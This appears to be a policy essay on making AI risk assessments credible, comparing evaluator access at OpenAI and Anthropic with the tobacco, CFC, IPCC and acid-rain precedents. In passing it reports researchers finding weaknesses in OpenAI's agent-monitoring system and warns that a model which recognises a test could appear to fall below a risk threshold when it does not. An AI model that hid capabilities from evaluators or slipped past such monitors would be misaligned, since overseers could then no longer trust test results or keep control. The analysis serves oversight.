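
OpenAI also agreed to let METR examine misbehaviour in its largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training in which a model learns by trial and error. It acknowledged in a footnote that this was less than METR had proposed. None of the four groups will check whether OpenAI keeps its own safety promises. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that in many cases OpenAI approves the members of the evaluators' teams and chooses which employees they may speak to. The magazine's publisher is suing OpenAI, but the evaluators describe these restrictions in their own announcements. Apollo can't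 publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it another way, but it may tell readers when OpenAI refuses.

This access falls well short of the employee-like access Sam Altman had promised, but it is still more than any cigarette maker allowed. Brown & Williamson, for example, never let an outsider spend four months inside the company with permission to publish.

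Anthropic's terms also have a gap, because METR cannot see customer data, model architecture or legally privileged information. There are ordinary reasons for all three exclusions, and nothing suggests that Anthropic uses legal privilege to hide safety research. But the tobacco companies did, and only a judge could override their privilege claims.

Evaluators do publish unwelcome findings. On 22 October METR reported that one of its employees and a colleague from Redwood Research had spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's system for monitoring its agents and had found several new weaknesses. Evaluators may be limited more by time than by reluctance to publish such findings. The researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack had six days on site and so much material that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, though they called the agents' judgement significantly worse than a human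 researcher's.

### Who pays the evaluators

METR is funded by donations. It takes no money from AI companies and refuses donations from employees of frontier developers. In August 2026 it announced commitments of about $71 million. By contrast, Anthropic directly pays Accenture, the consulting firm it named as its first embedded evaluator, and the two already run a joint business group, as Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out. A group of evaluators has published an open letter arguing against such commercial ties.

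An evaluator funded by donations instead of company fees can still depend on the companies it evaluates. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR admitted that its work relies on good relations with the companies and that this had affected its judgement. For example, it let participating companies drop out silently and set a fairly high bar for which redactions to contest. An evaluator that never contests redactions can end up providing only the appearance of scrutiny. METR deserves credit for disclosing this, and its admission is better evidence of the problem than anything its critics have found.

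The best test of a remedy comes from factories in Gujarat, India, which had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. The auditors depended on the factories for their fees, and they regularly reported readings just under the legal limit when the real figures were higher. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan worked with the state regulator to change this arrangement for a randomly chosen group of factories. The regulator assigned the auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, and sent other people to repeat some of the measurements. The results, published in 2013, showed that these auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory was within the limit, and that the factories then polluted less.

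The experiment changed several things at once, so its results don't isolate the effect of the central fund. It is also far easier to repeat a measurement of chimney smoke than of a model's tendency to deceive. But a government could copy the design by charging AI developers a fee, assigning the evaluators itself, and giving a second team enough access to repeat part of the work. It would struggle at first to find two teams, because OpenAI and Anthropic both rely on METR and few other groups have the skill to replace it.

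## Defences built into the assessment

Courts, disclosure laws and embedded evaluators can give an assessment body better evidence, but opponents can still attack what it writes. CFC makers disputed the danger to the ozone layer for 14 years before giving up, whereas the campaign against climate science has continued through six full IPCC reports. This difference may be due more to the products than to the assessors, so the institutions used in the CFC case may not work as well elsewhere.

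### The campaign for CFCs

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland worked out that CFCs would drift to the stratosphere and break apart in sunlight, releasing chlorine. Each chlorine atom could destroy many thousands of molecules of ozone, which absorbs the ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer. The industry arranged an American speaking tour for Richard Scorer, a British professor who dismissed the theory. The industry's defenders blamed volcanoes for much of the chlorine and pointed out that nobody had yet measured any loss of ozone. In 1975 DuPont promised in newspaper advertisements to stop making CFCs if "reputable evidence" showed that they endangered health by depleting the ozone layer.

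After the United States banned CFCs in most spray cans, the EPA proposed in 1980 to limit other uses too. Producers and users responded by forming the Alliance for Responsible CFC Policy, which represented about 500 companies. In 1979 the National Academy of Sciences had estimated that continued CFC production would eventually destroy about 16% of the ozone layer. By 1984 its estimate had fallen to 2–4% because chemists had measured the reactions more accurately, and the Alliance could now argue that the problem was shrinking. DuPont had already largely stopped looking for substitutes.

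In May 1985 three scientists from the British Antarctic Survey reported that the ozone above their Halley station was thinning every spring, to about two-thirds of its earlier thickness. No model had predicted this. The next year NASA scientists confirmed that their satellites had recorded the same low values, but researchers still disagreed about whether chlorine or unusual winds caused the thinning.

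The Alliance accepted the idea of international limits in September 1986, before anyone had settled that question. On 16 September 1987, governments signed the Montreal Protocol and agreed to halve CFC production by the end of the 1990s. The negotiators had deliberately set the ozone hole aside because nobody had proved its cause. Two weeks after the signing, scientists announced that measurements from aircraft flown into the hole showed that ozone fell sharply where levels of a reactive form of chlorine rose.

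Three senators had reminded DuPont's chairman, Richard Heckert, of the company's promise. On 4 March 1988 he replied that the evidence did not point to a need for dramatic cuts. On 15 March the Ozone Trends Panel, a group of more than 100 scientists that NASA had organized, reported that ozone over the northern mid-latitudes had fallen by 1.7 to 3% between 1969 and 1986. It concluded that man-made chlorine was the main cause of the Antarctic ozone hole. On 24 March DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs.

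The panel had reanalysed the original measurements instead of summarizing published papers. It rejected a claim of much larger global losses because the satellite instrument that supplied the data had deteriorated. Rejecting evidence that would have made its case look stronger probably made the panel harder to dismiss.

### Why the campaign ended

Strong science explains DuPont's decision, which came nine days after the panel reported, well, but the treaty less well. Governments signed the treaty while the cause of the ozone hole was still in dispute and the Academy's latest estimate was low.

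Commercial interest may explain the treaty better. CFCs brought in only about 2% of DuPont's revenue, and the company had the laboratories to develop substitutes. The substitutes would cost more, so customers would buy them only if governments restricted CFCs. International limits would restrict DuPont's foreign competitors too. But DuPont had no replacement ready for most uses in 1986. And if it had only wanted to create a market for substitutes, Heckert would have had no reason to resist deeper cuts in March 1988.

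Only five companies made CFCs in the United States, so one company's change of mind mattered a lot. But a small industry can also organize a campaign more easily, and hundreds of CFC users backed the Alliance.

The remaining explanation is the design of the assessments. After 1987 governments set up technical panels made up largely of engineers from companies that used CFCs. The political scientist Edward Parson argues in *Protecting the Ozone Layer* (2003) that these panels did much to speed up the phase-out. Electronics firms, for example, had considered one CFC essential for cleaning circuit boards. Engineers from AT&T and Northern Telecom tested alternatives, including water and a solvent made from citrus peel, and found that some boards needed no cleaning at all. After that, a company that said no substitute was possible had to explain why a competitor was using one. In 1990 governments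 agreed to end CFC production by 2000, and in 1992 they brought the date forward to 1996 for rich countries.

The engineers' panels started work after the treaty and DuPont's decision, so they cannot have caused either. Many of the engineers favoured replacement gases that their employers made or used, and some of those gases turned out to warm the planet strongly. Governments did not agree to cut these gases until 2016.

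The Protocol also requires governments to review its controls at least every four years on the basis of expert assessments. They can vote to tighten limits on substances already listed, and the vote binds every member without a new treaty. Opponents of a new finding therefore cannot rely on years of ratification debates in national parliaments to delay tighter limits.

### What the IPCC's rules protect

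The IPCC has no such link to binding limits, and its opponents have had more to lose. Its defences are mostly procedural.

| Feature | Protects against | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Governments nominate authors; an elected bureau of scientists selects them | The charge that one country or clique wrote the report | Months of selection |
| Two rounds of open review, with published replies | Mistakes, and the charge that authors ignored their critics | Tens of thousands of comments to answer |
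| Governments approve the summary line by line | Governments disowning the findings later | Blunt statements and awkward figures disappear |
| Fixed terms for probability and confidence | Exaggeration, and quotation without the uncertainty | Readers misunderstand the terms |
| Rules on errors and conflicts of interest | Scandals that outlast the mistake | More work for unpaid authors |

The IPCC's 2021 report on the physical science of climate change had 234 authors, who dealt with 78,007 comments. Anyone who declares relevant expertise, including sceptics, can register as a reviewer and later check how the authors answered. The IPCC added review editors in 1999, after the dispute over Ben Santer's chapter, to check that authors have considered the comments properly.

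Governments approve the summary for policymakers line by line, but not the chapters. They must reach consensus, and the chapter authors attend to confirm that each sentence still agrees with their chapters. A government can therefore remove a finding or make it vaguer, but should not be able to insert a false one. In Berlin in 2014, delegates deleted figures that compared emissions from groups of countries by income, and cut most of a section on international cooperation. The material stayed in the full report, which far fewer people read.

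Tony Oweke, writing for the Council on Foreign Relations, notes that approval has become harder as climate change has become more political. IPCC assessment cycles last six to seven years.

The fixed terms help only if readers understand them. In a 2009 experiment, David Budescu and colleagues asked Americans to interpret sentences from IPCC reports. The IPCC uses "very likely" to mean a probability of at least 90%, but participants typically took it to mean considerably less. They did better when the number appeared next to the words, which is an easy fix.

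In 2010, after the false claim about Himalayan glaciers came to light, the UN and the IPCC asked the InterAcademy Council, an organization of national science academies, to review the panel's procedures. The council found that the process had worked well overall but had failed in the case of the glaciers, because the authors kept the claim after a reviewer questioned it. It also found that some authors had expressed high confidence in statements too vague to be proved wrong. The council called for stronger review editors, clearer use of unpublished sources, and probabilities only where the evidence could support them. In 2011, the IPCC adopted a conflict-of-interest policy and a procedure for correcting errors.

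The IPCC's procedures did not stop the attacks, and the United States has now left the IPCC. But when the EPA repealed its finding on greenhouse gases in 2026, it relied on a legal argument and dropped the scientific one. The procedures may have helped make the science too hard to challenge in court, though so did thousands of studies that would exist without the IPCC.

### The acid-rain model that governments helped to build

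European governments protected an assessment differently in their talks on acid rain, which is caused by sulphur that drifts across borders from power stations and factories. In 1985 many of them each agreed to cut sulphur emissions by 30%. Britain refused, partly because it disputed how much damage its power stations were doing in Scandinavia.

For the next agreement, negotiators used RAINS, a computer model from the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis in Austria, which the United States, the Soviet Union and other countries had founded during the Cold War. The model started with each country's emissions and used measurements and weather data to estimate where the sulphur would land. It compared that with the "critical load", the amount that local soil and water could absorb without damage, and searched for the cheapest combination of cuts:

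sulphur landing in a place = sum of (each country's emissions × the share that lands there)

Suppose countries A and B each emit 100 units of sulphur. A lake district receives 20% of A's emissions and 5% of B's, so 25 units land there. If its critical load is 10, the excess is 15. Negotiators want to remove 60% of the excess, which would reduce the sulphur landing there to 16 units. A flat 30% cut removes 60 units of emissions but leaves 17.5 landing in the lake district. If A alone cuts 45 units, 16 remain. With equal costs per unit, the second plan costs a quarter less and protects the lakes better, but A pays for all of it and will want a justification.

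Governments supplied or checked the figures on energy use, emissions and costs, and national experts mapped the critical loads. A minister who disliked the result would therefore have had to dispute his own country's numbers. In the 1994 Oslo Protocol, governments used the 60% target as a guide and accepted different cuts for different countries. Britain promised to cut its emissions to 80% below their 1980 level by 2010.

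The model was only one reason, since Britain was also replacing coal with natural gas, which had made the cuts cheaper. Some countries also promised smaller cuts than those recommended on the basis of the model. Letting governments supply the inputs had a drawback too. RAINS took their energy forecasts as given and mostly covered filters and cleaner fuels, so it could not easily include lower energy use as a way to cut emissions. This may have made some cuts look more expensive than they were.

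### How the AI assessments are built

The UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024) sets out the rules for the first International AI Safety Report. The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) gives the basic rules for the UN panel.

| Feature | International AI Safety Report | UN panel |
|---|---|---|
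| Who chooses the experts | The chair picks the writers; governments nominate advisers | The Secretary-General proposes 40 names; the General Assembly appoints them |
| Industry's role | AI companies comment on drafts | Four members work mainly for large American technology firms |
| Government veto | None; the chair decides the wording | None over the text, but the Assembly can reconsider the panel's mandate in 2027 |
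| Updates | About once a year, with shorter updates in between | Once a year, with thematic briefs in between |
| Dissent | Advisers can ask for a footnote or an appendix | "Broad consensus", with no minority notes in the first report |
| Company data | No power to demand it | No power to demand it |

The Safety Report depends heavily on Bengio, who makes the final decisions on scope, writers and wording. This speeds up the report and prevents any government from weakening a sentence, but it also gives opponents a single person to attack. Britain commissioned the report, and its secretariat is in the UK's AI Security Institute, according to the International AI Safety Report (2026). A hostile government could use those ties to call it a British project.

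The UN panel has a broader claim to represent the world. No more than two members may share a nationality or an employer, and candidates must disclose their conflicts of interest. But the Council on Foreign Relations explains that the founding resolution left out most working procedures because governments could not agree on them. Unlike the IPCC, whose member governments set its rules, the panel has to write its own while producing a report every year.

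*UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* (Tucker, Dignum and colleagues, 2026) identified several gaps in the panel's report a week after its release. The report names its donors (Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund) but not the amounts or conditions. It contains no declarations of members' individual interests. It warns that developers assess their own systems, yet relies heavily on evidence from developers and groups close to them. Tucker and colleagues say that none of this proves improper influence. Dignum served on the UN advisory body that recommended creating the panel, so she is unlikely to be hostile to the idea.

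Their objection about dissent matters most for a doubt campaign. The panel is supposed to document disagreement as well as consensus, but readers of its report cannot tell which members disagreed about what. According to The National, panel co-chair Maria Ressa said that the panel had been cautious and had required broad scientific consensus before including a finding. Such a rule keeps out weak claims, but it can also keep out an early warning that only the specialists in a field are ready to accept, much as the IPCC once left faster ice loss out of its sea-level projections.

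On 21 September 2026 the panel published its first thematic brief, about the attack on Hugging Face. According to dpa-AFX's *UN Panel Calls For Stronger Safeguards As AI Agents Advance*, the panel's experts wrote that "the traditional model of safeguarding is unravelling". The brief appeared roughly two months after Hugging Face disclosed the attack, and the IPCC could not have produced a report in that time. But thematic briefs receive less scientific scrutiny than annual reports. The figures in this one match those METR published in August, after OpenAI let it investigate. If OpenAI had refused, the panel would have had much less to assess.

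On the same day, members of the panel warned against apocalyptic language. According to The Straits Times' *UN AI experts warn against ‘apocalyptic’ rhetoric on risks*, Bengio distinguished what scientists know from what they can only "plausibly extrapolate", on which experts still disagree. An assessment that labelled every finding as known or extrapolated would be harder to misquote.

### Which features could transfer

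Line-by-line government approval would work badly for AI assessments. Models can change several times while delegates negotiate, and the United States, which voted against the panel's appointment, could use a consensus rule to block sentences about its own companies. But governments can disown a report they haven't approved, as the United States did when it declined to back the Safety Report. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) proposed letting an advisory council change the wording by a two-thirds majority. This would prevent any single government from blocking a report, though a large bloc could still soften it.

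Published review comments and fixed terms for confidence would transfer more easily to AI assessments. Tucker and colleagues ask the UN panel for both. A six-week review would catch fewer mistakes than the IPCC's two rounds, but critics could still see how the authors had answered their comments. Fixed confidence terms would suit findings such as how often a model breaks an instruction in a given test, but would be much less useful for the probability of extinction, on which experts disagree widely.

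Engineers from competing companies could also help, as they did with CFCs. An employee of one AI company is well placed to judge another's claim that a safeguard is impossible or that a test result means nothing. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's public models and published what they found. The Center for AI Safety's *The US and China Begin a Dialogue on AI* relays a report that the two companies nearly agreed on another round of such tests in 2026. Rivals have a reason to look hard for faults, but their interests coincide on some questions, such as whether the whole industry should slow down.

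AI has no equivalent of the RAINS model, because nobody can calculate how much harm a given ability would cause. Governments could still copy the order of work by agreeing on a set of tests with developers before anyone runs them. A company would then find it harder to attack the method after a bad result.

**Recorded minority views** have been tried on a small scale. In the Safety Report's interim edition of May 2024, the Irish adviser Ciarán Seoighe recorded his concern that its language could make the outlook seem bleak whatever anyone did. The note did the report no obvious harm, and it makes it harder to accuse the report of suppressing dissent. But a campaigner could quote such notes to make dissent seem more widespread than it is, and Aklin and Urpelainen's results suggest that this would weaken public support for action. It would help to print how many experts held the minority view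 and what evidence would change their minds.

**Agreeing in advance on a trigger** would avoid the problem with DuPont's 1975 promise, which never defined "reputable evidence". DuPont could therefore decide for itself, 13 years later, whether it had seen any. The acid-rain negotiators did better because they agreed on critical loads and a percentage before dividing up the cuts.

For AI, companies have gone further than governments in setting risk thresholds. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to define the level at which a risk would become intolerable. The United Nations panel notes that leading developers have begun to restrict models that exceed "internally defined risk thresholds", but a company can revise a threshold it wrote itself. Governments said in Seoul that they would work on shared thresholds, but they still have none. In September 2026, 22 countries called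 for work on an international institution that could, among other things, bring governments together when AI crosses a threshold, according to dpa-AFX.

A trigger that requires only a meeting or the release of test data would be easier to agree on than one that bans a model, but it would also do less. Either kind would give a developer a reason to stop just short of the threshold, and a model that recognizes a test might appear to be below the threshold when it is not. Experts would need the power to revise the tests without reopening the whole agreement, just as governments can tighten the Montreal Protocol's limits.

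**Replication by several countries' institutes** has the longest record of the three. In 2024 the American and British institutes jointly tested a Claude model and OpenAI's o1 before release. That November, specialists from the United States, Britain and Singapore led a joint exercise on Meta's Llama 3.1 and found that small differences in how they ran a test could change the score. These trials were useful, but the institutes worked together rather than independently checking each other's results. Llama is also available for anyone to download, whereas testing an unreleased model requires its developer's permission and sometimes a government's.

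In 2026 the White House asked American developers not to give Britain's institute their new models before release. Anthropic stopped British officials from reviewing Claude Mythos 5.1, according to LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests*. The White House had reversed its request by 11 October, according to a *Telegraph* report relayed in The Business Times' *US reverses course on request that AI developers not share models*. Britain regained its access but had learned that another government could take it away. A treaty or a condition of sale could make that access more secure than a voluntary arrangement does.

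The benefit of replication depends on how different the tests are. If each institute has a 30% chance of missing a dangerous ability, and their mistakes are independent, three institutes will all miss it only 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 2.7% of the time. If all three run the same test and the model has learned to recognize it, the chance that they all miss the ability stays close to 30%. Institutes would therefore do best to repeat some of each other's tests exactly, to catch errors, and to keep some of their own tests secret from the developers and from each other.
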